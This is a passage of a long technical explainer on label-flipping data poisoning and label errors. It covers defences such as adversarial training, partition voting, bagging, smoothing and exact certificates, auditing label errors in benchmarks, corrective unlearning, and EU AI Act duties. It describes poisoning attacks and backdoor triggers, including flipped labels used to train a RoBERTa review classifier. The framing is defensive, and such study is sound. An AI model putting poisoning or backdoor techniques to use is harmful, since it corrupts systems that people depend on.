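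The correction helps even less when the flips are concentrated in one group. In the earlier example, an attacker flipped 200 labels in a group of 300 people who all deserved "yes". If 5,000 of the 10,000 records should be "yes", the error rate for that class is only 4%. The correction therefore raises the group's estimate from 33% to only about 35%, when the right figure is 100%. A separate table for the group would solve the problem, but the developer would have to know which group to examine and have trusted labels for it.

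### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes the model to harmful label flips during training, so that it learns not to depend on a few labels. It makes no assumption about error rates. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) presents FLORAL, a method of this kind for support vector machines.

A support vector machine gives each training example a weight. Examples that lie well on the correct side of the boundary have a weight of zero, so the position of the boundary depends only on the others. FLORAL uses the weights to choose its flips:

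1. Rank the training examples by their current weights.
2. Take a fixed number from the top of the list and flip the labels of a random selection of them.
3. Adjust all the weights by one small step to fit the resulting labels.
4. Go back to the original labels, choose new flips and repeat.

Bal and colleagues tested FLORAL on 2,000 artificial points in two classes. They flipped the labels of points far from a linear decision boundary and measured accuracy on clean test labels. The table gives the accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five runs, in percent:

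| Labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary support vector machine | Correction for random flips | Nearest-neighbour relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 96.8 | 94.0 | 88.1 |
| 5% | 96.6 | 95.7 | 94.0 | 88.1 |
| 10% | 90.7 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 89.4 |
| 15% | 91.7 | 82.3 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| 20% | 86.5 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 77.1 |
| 25% | 76.8 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 72.1 |

FLORAL did much better than the other methods when 15% or 20% of labels were flipped. Differences of about a percentage point mean little, because FLORAL's accuracy was higher with 15% of labels flipped than with 10%.

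The correction in the fourth column assumes uniform noise. Bal and colleagues adjusted it to the true flip rate, but it still did worse than the ordinary machine in five of the six rows. Knowing how many labels were wrong didn't help, because the method relied on a false assumption about which ones were wrong.

The second test used 50,000 film reviews and RoBERTa, a language model that Bal and colleagues had trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. With 40% of the training labels flipped, RoBERTa's accuracy was 77.2%. Accuracy rose to 86.4% when FLORAL classified the reviews using RoBERTa's features. But an ordinary support vector machine using the same features reached 85.8%, so adversarial training accounts for only about 0.6 points of the 9.2-point gain.

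FLORAL in effect corrected between 25% and 35% of the flipped labels in the artificial data. It also did better than the other defences when tested against alfa and greedy search, two attacks described earlier. These results are for known attacks, and Bal and colleagues acknowledge that FLORAL may do worse against others.

### Partition voting

A certificate covers every attack within its limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain one by counting votes:

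1. Sort the training examples by their content, such as pixel values, and deal them out in turn to a fixed number of parts. The labels play no role.
2. Train one model on the labels in each part. Fix the order of the data and all random choices, so that the same labels always produce the same model.
3. Let the models vote on each new input, and settle ties by a fixed rule.

Each label belongs to one part, so flipping a label can change at most one vote. If the division depended on the labels, a flip could move an example from one part to another and change two votes.

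A changed vote can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the prediction survives any

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

flips, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. A vote of 35 to 15 becomes 26 to 24 after nine changes, so the prediction survives nine changed models. A tenth makes it 25 to 25, and the tie rule decides. An attacker who puts 100 flips into one part still changes only one vote.

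More parts allow larger certificates, but each model then has fewer labels to learn from. Levine and Feizi reduce this problem by using the fact that a label-flipping attacker can't alter the examples. They first train a network on all the images without labels and let every model use its features. The last column of the table gives the number of flips for which half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified:

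| Images | Parts | Labels per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified flips for half of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| German traffic signs | 400 | 98 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

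The shared features greatly improve accuracy. A variant that also protects against altered images can't use them, so each model has to learn from its own part of the data alone. With 1,000 parts, the accuracy of the vote on CIFAR-10 fell to 44.5%.

With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, training took about 20 seconds per part, or five and a half hours in total on one graphics processor, plus the time to learn the features. The parts can be trained in parallel. Every new picture then has to go through all 1,000 classifiers, although they share the computationally heavy step of computing the features.

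### Ordinary bagging

AESIA recommends bagging, which trains many models on random samples of the data and takes a vote, as a random forest does. Each sample comes from the whole dataset, so the samples overlap. If each sample is as large as the dataset and the same example can be drawn more than once, a given label appears in about 63% of the samples. With 50 models, one flipped label could affect about 32 votes, so counting votes alone can't guarantee that a 35 to 15 result would stay the same after one flip.

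Smaller samples make a guarantee possible. Suppose 100 of 60,000 labels are wrong and each model trains on 100 randomly drawn examples. The chance that a sample contains no wrong label is

$$\left(1-\frac{100}{60{,}000}\right)^{100}\approx 0.85$$

Only about 15% of the votes can change, so a lead of 70% to 30% would shrink to 55% to 45% at worst. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) prove a tighter limit of this type in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*. They certified correct predictions for 91.1% of test images of handwritten digits, even if an attacker changed, added or removed 100 training examples.

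This reasoning concerns the vote shares over all possible samples, which the developer must estimate from a limited number of models. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore calls bagging's guarantees probabilistic, while the guarantee from separate parts is certain. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces random sampling with a fixed hash-based rule that limits how many models any one example can influence. A provider who follows AESIA's advice with standard software may get a more stable model but will not get a certificate.

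### Randomized smoothing

Rosenfeld and colleagues use every label for every prediction but add noise of their own. Imagine that the developer flips each label with probability $q$, trains a model, notes its prediction, and repeats this many times. The final answer is the most common prediction. A few flips by an attacker make little difference among so many random ones. For two classes, if the winning answer has a share $p$ of the predictions, it survives any number of flips $r$ with

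$$r\le\frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\!\big(\tfrac{q}{1-q}\big)}$$

If $q$ is 40% and $p$ is 99%, the prediction is guaranteed to survive up to 19 flips. If $q$ is 10% and $p$ is still 99%, it isn't guaranteed to survive even one. More noise makes each of the attacker's flips matter less, but it also makes the models less accurate and usually lowers $p$.

Certifying ten flips at $q=10\%$ requires the losing answer's share to be below about $1.4\times10^{-16}$, which is too small to confirm by training models on random labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use a least-squares classifier, like the one in the email example. Its score is a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend only on the features, so they can calculate an upper limit on the losing share directly, without drawing random labels. The extra computation for each prediction grows in proportion to the number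 of training examples.

They tested the method on a set of 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish. Without a defence, 23 flips or fewer could change the prediction for more than 99% of the test pictures. With smoothing, 81.3% of the test pictures had a correct prediction guaranteed to survive 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, smoothing certified a correct prediction for half of the test images against 175 flips, compared with 392 for partition voting. Smoothing did badly on the full set of handwritten digits, where Levine and Feizi put its accuracy below 60%.

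### Exact certificates

Partition voting assumes that a single flip always changes a model's vote, although it may take several. An exact certificate gives the true limit on how many flips can be tolerated, so it can also be used to compare how well different types of model resist them.

In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues developed the first exact certificate for neural networks. An extremely wide network behaves like a support vector machine with a particular measure of similarity between examples, so they don't have to retrain the model for every candidate set of flips. The conditions for an optimal support vector machine are known equations, and substituting them for the training step turns the attacker's two-level problem into a single one with yes-or-no variables and linear constraints, which standard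 software can solve.

Sabanayagam and colleagues applied this method to networks that classify the members of a graph, such as people linked by friendships. In one small social network, a single flipped label reduced a model's accuracy by 50%. As the number of flips increased, the damage often stopped growing for a while. The method is practical only for a few hundred labels, because the computing time can grow exponentially.

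*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* removes this obstacle by setting the limit on each training example's weight so low that every example reaches it, whatever its label. The model then works like a nearest-neighbour vote in which closer examples count more, so the ranking method described earlier finds the worst flips. On CIFAR-10, some correct predictions from a single model trained on all the data were still certified against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Partition voting with 1,000 parts can certify predictions against at most 500 flips.

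The same study combines exact certificates with voting. It calculates how many flips would change each model's vote, then finds the fewest total flips that would change the result. If every vote in a 35-to-15 result takes four flips to change, the prediction survives at least 39 flips instead of nine.

With ten parts on CIFAR-10, this method certified 219 flips for half of the correctly classified images, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts and the same type of model. That is a gain of 26.5%, but Levine and Feizi certified 392 flips with a different type of model. Computing a certificate for CIFAR-10 took between five seconds and almost two minutes per prediction, depending on the number of parts.

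These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network, they are approximations that become more accurate as the network gets wider.

### What the guarantee covers

Rosenfeld and colleagues recommend certificates for loan and parole decisions because certificates protect each individual rather than an average. But a certificate only guarantees that a prediction will stay the same, and the prediction may be wrong.

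The group of 300 with 200 flipped labels shows the difference. If the developer divides the data into 50 parts, each part contains about six people from the group, four of them with wrong labels. The models might vote 40 to 10 for "no", and the certificate would then cover at least 14 flips. Everyone in the group should get "yes", so the certificate would cover a wrong answer that the attacker caused.

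A certificate guarantees that the prediction would be the same if the model were trained on any set of labels that differs from the received labels in at most $r$ places. To conclude that training on the correct labels would have given the same prediction, the developer needs evidence that at most $r$ of the received labels are wrong. In the example, 200 are wrong and the certificate covers up to 14 flips, so the guarantee does not extend to the correct labels.

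Ordinary human error can also exceed the limit. In the earlier CIFAR-10 study, 9% of the majority labels were wrong, which amounts to about 4,500 pictures. The certificate for half of the test images covers only 392 wrong labels. Most of the 4,500 errors probably do little harm, but the proof doesn't cover that many.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that the guarantee also applies to inputs with a backdoor trigger, provided that the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data. But the label-only backdoor that Dey and Islam reproduced used 1,500 flips, nearly four times as many as the certificate covers.

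A contractor who labels a tenth of the data could easily exceed any of these limits. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the vote-counting proof to other kinds of data and other ways of dividing them. By the same reasoning, a developer with 50 contractors could put each contractor's labels in a separate part of the data. The outcome of a 35 to 15 vote would then stay the same even if nine contractors were dishonest, however many labels each of them flipped. This works only if the contractors can't alter the examples used to learn the models' shared features.

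Most certificates treat each prediction separately, as if the attacker could use all their flips against one person, but the attacker has to choose one set of flips for everybody. Sabanayagam et al. and Chen et al. also calculate how many predictions a single set of flips could change, which is a more useful measure of the total damage an attack could do to a system.

### Rare classes split across many parts

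A vote can have high average accuracy and still fail completely on a rare class. Suppose 200 of 10,000 insurance claims are fraudulent and the developer divides them into 1,000 parts of ten. At most 200 parts contain a fraud, so the other 800 or more models are trained only on honest claims and label every claim "honest". Every fraudulent claim passes by at least 800 votes to 200, and that result is certified to withstand at least 299 label flips. The system's accuracy is still 98%.

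The developer can't divide the frauds evenly among the parts, because this would require using the labels. With 20 parts, each model trains on about ten frauds, but no certificate can exceed ten flips.

In the attendance system, each employee has 20 photographs. If the developer divides all the photographs at random into 50 parts, about two thirds of the parts will contain none of Marta. At most 20 models can recognise her, so a correct prediction of her name can be certified against at most ten flips. No method could do much better, since 11 flips would put the wrong name on most of her photographs.

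Gosch and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on a network of research papers in seven subject areas. A single model trained on all the labels was 79% accurate. When the labels were split into 80 parts, with one model trained on each, accuracy fell to about 40%. With 281 parts, each model had four labels on average, fewer than the number of subjects.

Gosch and colleagues address this by letting each model create more labels for itself. The model first spreads the labels in its part along the links between papers, then adds its own most confident predictions and trains again. The certificate remains valid because each model's extra labels depend only on the labels in its own part. They report much stronger guarantees and competitive accuracy. But a model whose part has no labeled example of a rare class has no labels for that class to spread.

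The traffic sign results show that good features can compensate for few labels. With 400 parts, each model had an average of about two labels for each of the 43 signs, yet the vote was right 95.8% of the time. That accuracy is also an average, so a developer should calculate accuracy and certified flips separately for each class.

Exact certificates may help here because they need fewer parts. On handwritten digits, the method that combines them with voting certified robustness to 356 flips when the training data was divided into 12 parts, and to 82 when it was divided into 1,200. If the developer divided the insurance claims into 12 parts, each model would learn from about 17 frauds.

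## Testing a system when the test labels are also suspect

When one supplier labels a whole file and gets 5% of the labels wrong, randomly splitting the file into training and test sets leaves about 5% of the test labels wrong too, with the same kinds of errors.

In RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, the training and test labels have similar errors. Researchers use the collection to compare programs that sort documents into 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a review in which seven students inspected every page over about two years. They found faulty labels on 10.5% of the training pages and 10.8% of the test pages. The labels were also wrong in the same way in every part of the collection. When the reviewers could assign a better label to a page filed as a letter,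 they chose "memo" 84% of the time.

Only some of these faults are flips. Across the whole collection, 3.8% of pages were mislabeled although one of the 16 categories was correct. Another 5.2% fitted none of the categories, and 1.5% fitted more than one.

### Measured and true accuracy

Suppose there are two possible labels, a model is right with probability $a$, and a share $r$ of the test labels are wrong at random. The model scores a point if it and the label are both right, or if both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

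$$m=a(1-r)+(1-a)\,r$$

A model that is right 95% of the time scores only 90.5% when 5% of the test labels are wrong, and a perfect model scores 95%. A developer who knows the share of wrong labels, $r$, can calculate the true accuracy $a$ from the measured accuracy $m$ using $a=(m-r)/(1-2r)$. Random label errors also shrink the differences between models' scores. Models that are right 95% and 93% of the time score 90.5% and 88.7%, so the better one still scores higher on average, but the developer needs more test cases to detect the difference.

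The result is different if the model has learned the errors. Let $s$ be the share of wrong test labels that the model reproduces. With two labels, it gives the right answer on the others, so

$$m-a=r\,(2s-1)$$

When 5% of test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. A model that reproduces every wrong label and makes no other mistakes scores 100%, although it is right only 95% of the time. Random label errors therefore make a good model look worse than it is, while systematic errors can hide the harm a bad model does. The score alone can't separate the two cases, because a score of 95% could also come from a model that is right only 90% of the time.

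RVL-CDIP contains the harmful kind of error. Larson and Leach corrected the labels of 1,166 test pages and checked how LayoutLMv3, a model that reads a page's text, layout and image, had classified them after training on the original labels. The model gave the old, wrong label for 75.8% of these pages and the right one for 15.7%. With more than two labels, the gap between measured and true accuracy is the difference between those two percentages multiplied by $r$, the share of test labels that are wrong. On the 36,446 test pages with a settled label, LayoutLMv3's accuracy measured with the old labels was therefore about 1.9 percentage points too high.

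Memorization may explain some of this. The audit found a near-copy in the training data for 35% of all test pages and 48% of the relabelled ones. If both copies have the same wrong label, a model that has memorized the training copy will be marked correct for repeating that label on the test copy.

### Errors in widely used test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten test sets of images, text and audio. They used confident learning to find suspicious labels and had five paid workers check each one, except in the two largest sets, where workers checked only a sample. About half of the suspicious labels were wrong. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for quick sketches.

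In one study, correcting the label errors found in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, hardly changed the ranking of 34 models on the full test set. But the ranking nearly reversed on the 1,428 images for which workers who checked the labels agreed on a different one. On those images, the correction moved NASNet from first place to 29th and ResNet-18, a much smaller network, from last to first.

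The way the researchers chose the images may explain part of this reversal. They used a network called ResNet-50 to find suspicious labels, and they included an image in this group only if the workers preferred the label ResNet-50 had suggested. This gave similar networks an advantage, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to second.

The RVL-CDIP audit doesn't have this problem, because people reviewed every page, and its results still support the same conclusion. LayoutLMv3 and Donut, the two most accurate of 25 models by the old labels, were the only two that lost accuracy when Larson and Leach scored the same predictions against the corrected labels. A simpler classifier, which combines word counts with ready-made image features, moved from fifth place to second, though it was only 0.2 points ahead of LayoutLMv3 in a single training run. Rankings changed more for systems that turn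 questions into database queries, where *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between the rankings before and after correction.

The 2021 study also missed many errors in ImageNet. It confirmed faults in about 6% of the labels, but experts who checked a sample that included images not suspected of errors estimated nearly 20%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, later annotated all 50,000 test images from scratch and put the share of wrong labels at about 12%. Much of the difference arises because the experts also counted a label as faulty if the image showed a second object with an equally good label. Without those cases, the experts' figures give about 9%.

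The new labels raised the accuracy of general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 by 5 to 6 points, but models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2 points. The scoring accepted any valid label for an image with several objects, which made the test easier for every model. The models trained on ImageNet probably gained less because they had already learned its labelling patterns, including its errors.

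Developers often build a harder test from the cases their models get wrong, but this also gathers label errors into the test. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on the ImageNet test images and found 1,892 that all of them got wrong. Among those for which new annotation gave a clear verdict, 61% were mislabeled, compared with 11.1% of all images. A company that kept only the hardest applications for public aid could likewise be testing its system mostly on the office's mistakes.

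### Building a trusted set

To measure accuracy properly, a developer needs a set of independently verified examples, drawn at random from the cases the system will face, with no near-copies of training examples. The reviewers should not work for the original supplier, and they should judge each example without seeing the recorded label or the model's prediction, since either could sway them in a doubtful case. The students who reviewed RVL-CDIP saw the recorded category and judged whether the page met its criteria, which is faster but may have let some doubtful labels through.

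At least two people should review each example. When Northcutt and colleagues asked experts to check 1,934 ImageNet images, the reviewers agreed on 77% of them and settled the rest in a joint discussion. They averaged 67 seconds per image, compared with 5 for the paid workers. Adding reviewers doesn't correct a misunderstanding they all share. Volkov and colleagues had to revise their guidelines repeatedly as annotators found new borderline cases.

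Language models cannot yet safely replace the reviewers. Two models that Guo used as judges found wrong labels on 4% of the images in ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, while a person who labelled the images blind found 10%. Models can still help people recheck labels. In an earlier case study that Volkov and colleagues describe, trained annotators rechecked difficult images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them and accepted its answer about half the time.

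Rechecking only the test cases that the model got wrong biases its score upwards. Each correction can turn a recorded mistake into a success, while cases where the model reproduced a wrong label go unchecked. It also leaves the label error rate unknown. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, took its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on. It acknowledges that only a random audit would establish the overall error rate.

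### How many labels to check

If a share $p$ of the labels are wrong, $n$ random checks miss all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance of meeting at least one flip is therefore

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Flip rate | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.4% (two employees with swapped names) | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of randomly chosen labels a developer needs to check to be likely to find a flipped one is three divided by the flip rate. If 300 checks find no flipped labels, the flip rate is probably below 1%, but the developer can't claim that it is much lower.

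The figures in the table apply only if the reviewer recognises every flip. A reviewer who notices only 80% of them needs 373 checks instead of 299 at a flip rate of 1%, and will underestimate the rate by a fifth. Planting flips in the data, which Ivezic recommends for testing the review process, can show what share of flips a reviewer notices. Allowing for missed errors can change an estimate considerably. For part of a test set called ImageNet-Hard, Guo raised the estimated error rate from 41%, based on one person's blind labels, to 57%.

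Finding a flip takes fewer trusted examples than measuring accuracy does. With 300 trusted examples, a measured accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. If only 30 of those belong to a certain group and the model recognises 27, the margin for that group is about 11 points.

### Checks by class, group and source

A random sample of the whole dataset includes only a few people from a small group, and an attack on a rare class may hardly change overall accuracy. If the developer instead checks five people drawn at random from the earlier group of 300, where 200 labels were flipped, the chance that all five labels are right is about 0.4%.

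Error rates can also differ widely between classes. In RVL-CDIP, the reviewers found faults in an average of 10.5% of labels, but the rate was 31% for letters and 1.5% for résumés.

Sampling by recorded class can miss flipped labels, however. Dahme relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars, so a reviewer who listened to every recording labelled "truck" would have found nothing wrong. The flips were among some 5,700 training recordings labelled "car", and a reviewer would have to check about 360 of those at random for a 95% chance of finding one. Dahme recommends an alert on each class's results after every training run. But the attacker he describes can edit the annotation files and the files that define the split. That attacker could also flip the labels of trucks in the test set, and the alert would not trigger.

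A developer should therefore also draw checks from each labeller, batch, office and period, and from cases where the model disagrees with the label. This can reveal errors in groups that nobody thought to define. To get an overall error rate from such a sample, the developer has to weight each part by its share of the data. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, gives an example. Automatic checks agreed on 88.9% of the labels, and 2.37% of those were wrong. They disagreed on the other 11.1%, and 66.8% of those were wrong. The overall rate is

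$$0.889\times2.37\%+0.111\times66.8\%\approx9.5\%$$

The estimate fell to 2.1% after an expert reviewed all the disagreements. That figure assumes the expert made no mistakes, which the study could not check because it had only one expert.

Even a large sample can underestimate the rate of label errors. An earlier study of RVL-CDIP checked 1,000 training pages from each category and found errors in 8.1% of them, not counting pages with several valid labels. The full review found errors in 9.0%, a larger difference than chance would explain. Larson and Leach suggest that reviewers who see a whole category learn to notice problems that don't stand out in a sample, such as press releases filed under two different categories.

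### When nobody can settle the label

Some labels remain uncertain after every reasonable check. The simplest response is to leave those cases out, as Northcutt and colleagues did when their workers could not agree on one label. But unclear cases are often the hard ones, so the remaining test may be easier than real use.

Reporting a range is safer. Suppose reviewers settle 940 of 1,000 test cases and the model is right on 900 of those 940. Its accuracy is 95.7% if the 60 unclear cases are excluded, 90% if it is wrong on all of them, and 96% if it is right on all of them. Guo did the same with the images that every classifier got wrong. The error rate stayed between 60% and 63% whether the unclear labels were counted as all right or all wrong, so they didn't affect the conclusion.

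If an example has several defensible labels, the test can accept any of them or record how the reviewers' votes split. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) uses graded labels of this kind and counts a label as wrong only when the error is certain.

When nobody knows the correct label, as in some of the police-complaint cases, none of these methods can supply it. The developer can still measure how often the system agrees with investigators, but should not call the result accuracy. If the range is too wide to show that the system works, more computation won't help, and the developer has no basis for relying on the system in those cases.

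### Retraining on corrected labels

If a developer discovers flipped labels after a system is in use, they should correct the test labels before repairing the model. Otherwise the repaired model may score worse than the faulty one, because it no longer reproduces the errors in the test labels.

The usual fix is to correct the training labels and train again. When Larson and Leach did this for 13 models, the retrained models scored 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points higher on the corrected test pages than the original models had on the original test. The gains were much larger on 1,002 pages from other sources, where the seven models that use only the page image improved by 10 to 15.7 points and LayoutLMv3 rose from 83.7% to 97.2%. Almost all of LayoutLMv3's gain came from handwritten pages. A developer who looked only at the usual test set would have greatly underestimated the harm from the old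 labels.

Relabelling accounts for only part of the improvement, because the researchers also removed some 23,000 training pages that they could not assign to a single category. The comparison still shows what a full review can achieve, though few developers can afford to pay people to look at 400,000 pages.

### Removing the influence of bad examples

More often, the developer finds only some of the flips. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested corrective unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove the harmful effects of bad data when the developer has identified only part of it.

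One experiment swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, which is 10% of all labels. The retrained model improved steadily as the developer found and removed more of the flipped examples. This makes sense because right and wrong labels were equally common among the cats and dogs, so each deletion increased the majority of right ones. Correcting a label instead of deleting it would increase that majority by twice as much.

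In another experiment, researchers put a small white trigger on 500 images, 1% of the data, and gave them all the same label. Retraining did not help until the developer had found more than 80% of these images, because the rest were enough to keep the backdoor working. A later paper, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), likewise describes existing methods as degrading rapidly below 80%.

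Selective synaptic dampening did better against the trigger. It weakens parameters that matter much more for the known bad examples than for the rest of the data. It removed the backdoor when the developer had found only 10% of the bad images, but accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images fell by about nine points. It did nothing against the swapped cat and dog labels. Goel and colleagues found that the backdoor depended heavily on a few parameters, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many.

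There is no good shortcut yet for ordinary label flips. Goel and colleagues assume that the known bad examples are a random sample of all the bad ones, but a developer who learns of the problem from Marta's complaint has only the flips that affect Marta. A developer who finds some flips should use them to trace the source, recheck everything else from that source, and retrain. The developer should judge the repair by testing the new model on trusted labels, as Dey and Islam did in their backdoor experiments, not by the number of flips removed.

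### Past decisions

Retraining changes only future predictions. Marta's record still shows 80 hours for every month the system logged her as Luis, and an applicant the public-aid system wrongly refused still hasn't received the aid.

To find the people affected, the developer needs the date the faulty version came into use and the inputs it received. The developer can then run those inputs through the repaired model and have a person review every case where the result differs. If the repaired model changes 300 of 12,000 decisions, staff can review all 300. They should also review a random sample of the other 11,700, because the repaired model may still make some of the old errors.

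If a company has deleted the inputs, for example to protect employees' privacy, it has to rely on other records. An employer could compare the attendance log with shift plans and computer log-ins, and ask employees to check their own hours. If the system confused Marta and Luis only some of the time, swapping all their records would create new errors.

The review should happen before the next round of training. Otherwise, any wrong refusals that the faulty public-aid model caused will become training labels.

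## Why high-risk systems need label checks, and what European law requires

AESIA asks providers of high-risk systems to take wrong labels into account even when nobody acted in malice. The agency does not set out its reasons step by step, but they seem to be these:

1. The system learns from labels whose supplier the provider can neither control nor verify.
2. Wrong labels make the system worse, whatever caused them.
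3. When a high-risk system makes a mistake, somebody may lose a job, a benefit or their liberty, and can seldom find out why.
4. The provider should therefore look for wrong labels without waiting for signs of an attack.

This is a good argument for checking labels but a weaker one for changing them automatically. For some systems, it is instead a reason for the provider not to build them at all.

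### The harm that wrong labels do

Wrong labels do not always make a system much worse. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, a random forest lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on handwritten digits when 20% of the training labels were random errors. A provider whose label errors are also random could spend months correcting them with almost no improvement in accuracy.

But the provider can't know that the errors are scattered until it checks the labels. If they are concentrated in one group, like the 200 flips in the earlier example, they can do serious harm while barely changing the overall accuracy. That possibility is enough to justify a check, provided that the check doesn't take too long. If a caseworker needs half an hour to decide an old application again, 300 checks take 150 hours, or about four weeks of one person's time. That is a small amount of work for a system that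 will decide thousands of applications a year.

The best-documented attacks hit spam filters and antivirus products, which are not high-risk systems. In policing and medicine, where many high-risk systems are used, most of the evidence concerns wrong labels caused by pressure on officials, payments that reward certain labels, and honest confusion. A provider that waited for signs of an attack would have no reason to look for these errors. For high-risk systems, the most important part of AESIA's definition is therefore that it also covers errors made without malice.

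### What the affected person can see

Recital 58 of the EU AI Act describes people who apply for public assistance as typically dependent on it and vulnerable in relation to the authorities. An applicant who is refused does not see the old cases from which the system learned. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. The explanation might include the applicant's income and household size, but it would probably not reveal that officials had wrongly refused most similar applicants in the training data.

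Marta will notice that she has been paid for half her hours, even if she doesn't know that somebody swapped two names in a training set. Many applicants for public aid don't know exactly what they are entitled to, so they are less able to tell when a decision is wrong. Complaints are therefore a poor substitute for label checks in a benefits system, though they may work fairly well in an attendance system.

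### Labels that nobody can verify

If the provider cannot verify the labels, it cannot reliably find the wrong ones. Usually it can verify some of them with extra work, and then checking a random sample solves the problem. A second reviewer may still confirm a false label when the whole file is false, for example because a police officer planted the drugs it describes.

Some labels, such as those in the police-complaint system, may be impossible to check. An algorithm that compares a disputed complaint with similar ones can only show that the complaint's label is unusual.

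The AI Act does not expressly forbid a provider to build a system on such labels, but it makes this hard to do lawfully. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level in the instructions for use. A provider without trustworthy test labels has no accuracy figure to declare. Article 10 also requires providers to identify shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance, and how to address them. If the shortcomings cannot be fixed, the provider should leave out the part of the system that depends on those labels, or not sell the system.

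A serious objection is that, without the system, the officials who produced the wrong labels would keep deciding by hand. If an office wrongly refuses 30% of the applicants who qualify, a model that copies its decisions may be no worse for the average applicant. But the provider cannot show this without correct answers for a sample of cases, which it lacks. A model can also spread one office's errors to others. AESIA expects national, regional and local authorities to use its example system for public aid, so applicants could face the same mistake wherever they apply.

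### Checking labels and changing them

In its glossary, AESIA tells providers to apply techniques that detect relabelled data, but the procedure it then describes changes labels, by giving each example the label of its neighbours. In the earlier example of five carers who correctly received aid under an exception, that procedure would have changed all five approvals to refusals.

The argument supports searching for suspicious labels and then reviewing the original files, but it does not support automatic relabelling in a system where the unusual cases are people whose rights differ from most people's.

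### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. The product rule covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under an EU law listed in Annex I, if an outside body must assess the product. AESIA's insulin system is an example, because Annex I includes medical device law.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Under essential services, it includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits, assess people's creditworthiness, or set prices for life and health insurance. The entry on creditworthiness exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The same technology can be high-risk in one use and not in another. For example, these rules do not require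 label checks for a face-recognition program that only sorts someone's holiday photographs.

A provider may argue that its system poses no significant risk even though the system falls in an area listed in Annex III. The provider must then document this assessment before selling the system. The 2026 amendments still require the provider to register the system in an EU database, as the Council of the EU noted when negotiators agreed on the amendments in May.

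The EU AI Act's *Annex III* (2024) covers remote biometric identification, but not systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The attendance system in AESIA's example compares each passing face with everyone on the register, so it identifies people. If employees instead held up a staff card and the camera only checked that the face matched the card, the system would fall outside the biometrics rule, although the employment rules might still apply if the employer used it to evaluate staff.

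The card would also make flipped labels less dangerous. If the model had learned to recognise Marta as Luis, it would reject her at the door when she showed her own card. She would complain on the first morning, instead of discovering the problem on her payslip.

### One wrong label under three provisions

Suppose an official wrongly refused aid to a carer, and the refusal is now in the training data. Three provisions may apply to it:

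| Provision | Subject | Does the wrong refusal fall under it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(3) | Errors in training, validation and test data | Yes, whatever the cause |
| Article 15(4) | Resilience to errors and faults, and feedback loops | Yes, if it influences later decisions that become new labels; otherwise this is debatable |
| Article 15(5) | Attacks, including data poisoning | Only if somebody falsified it on purpose |

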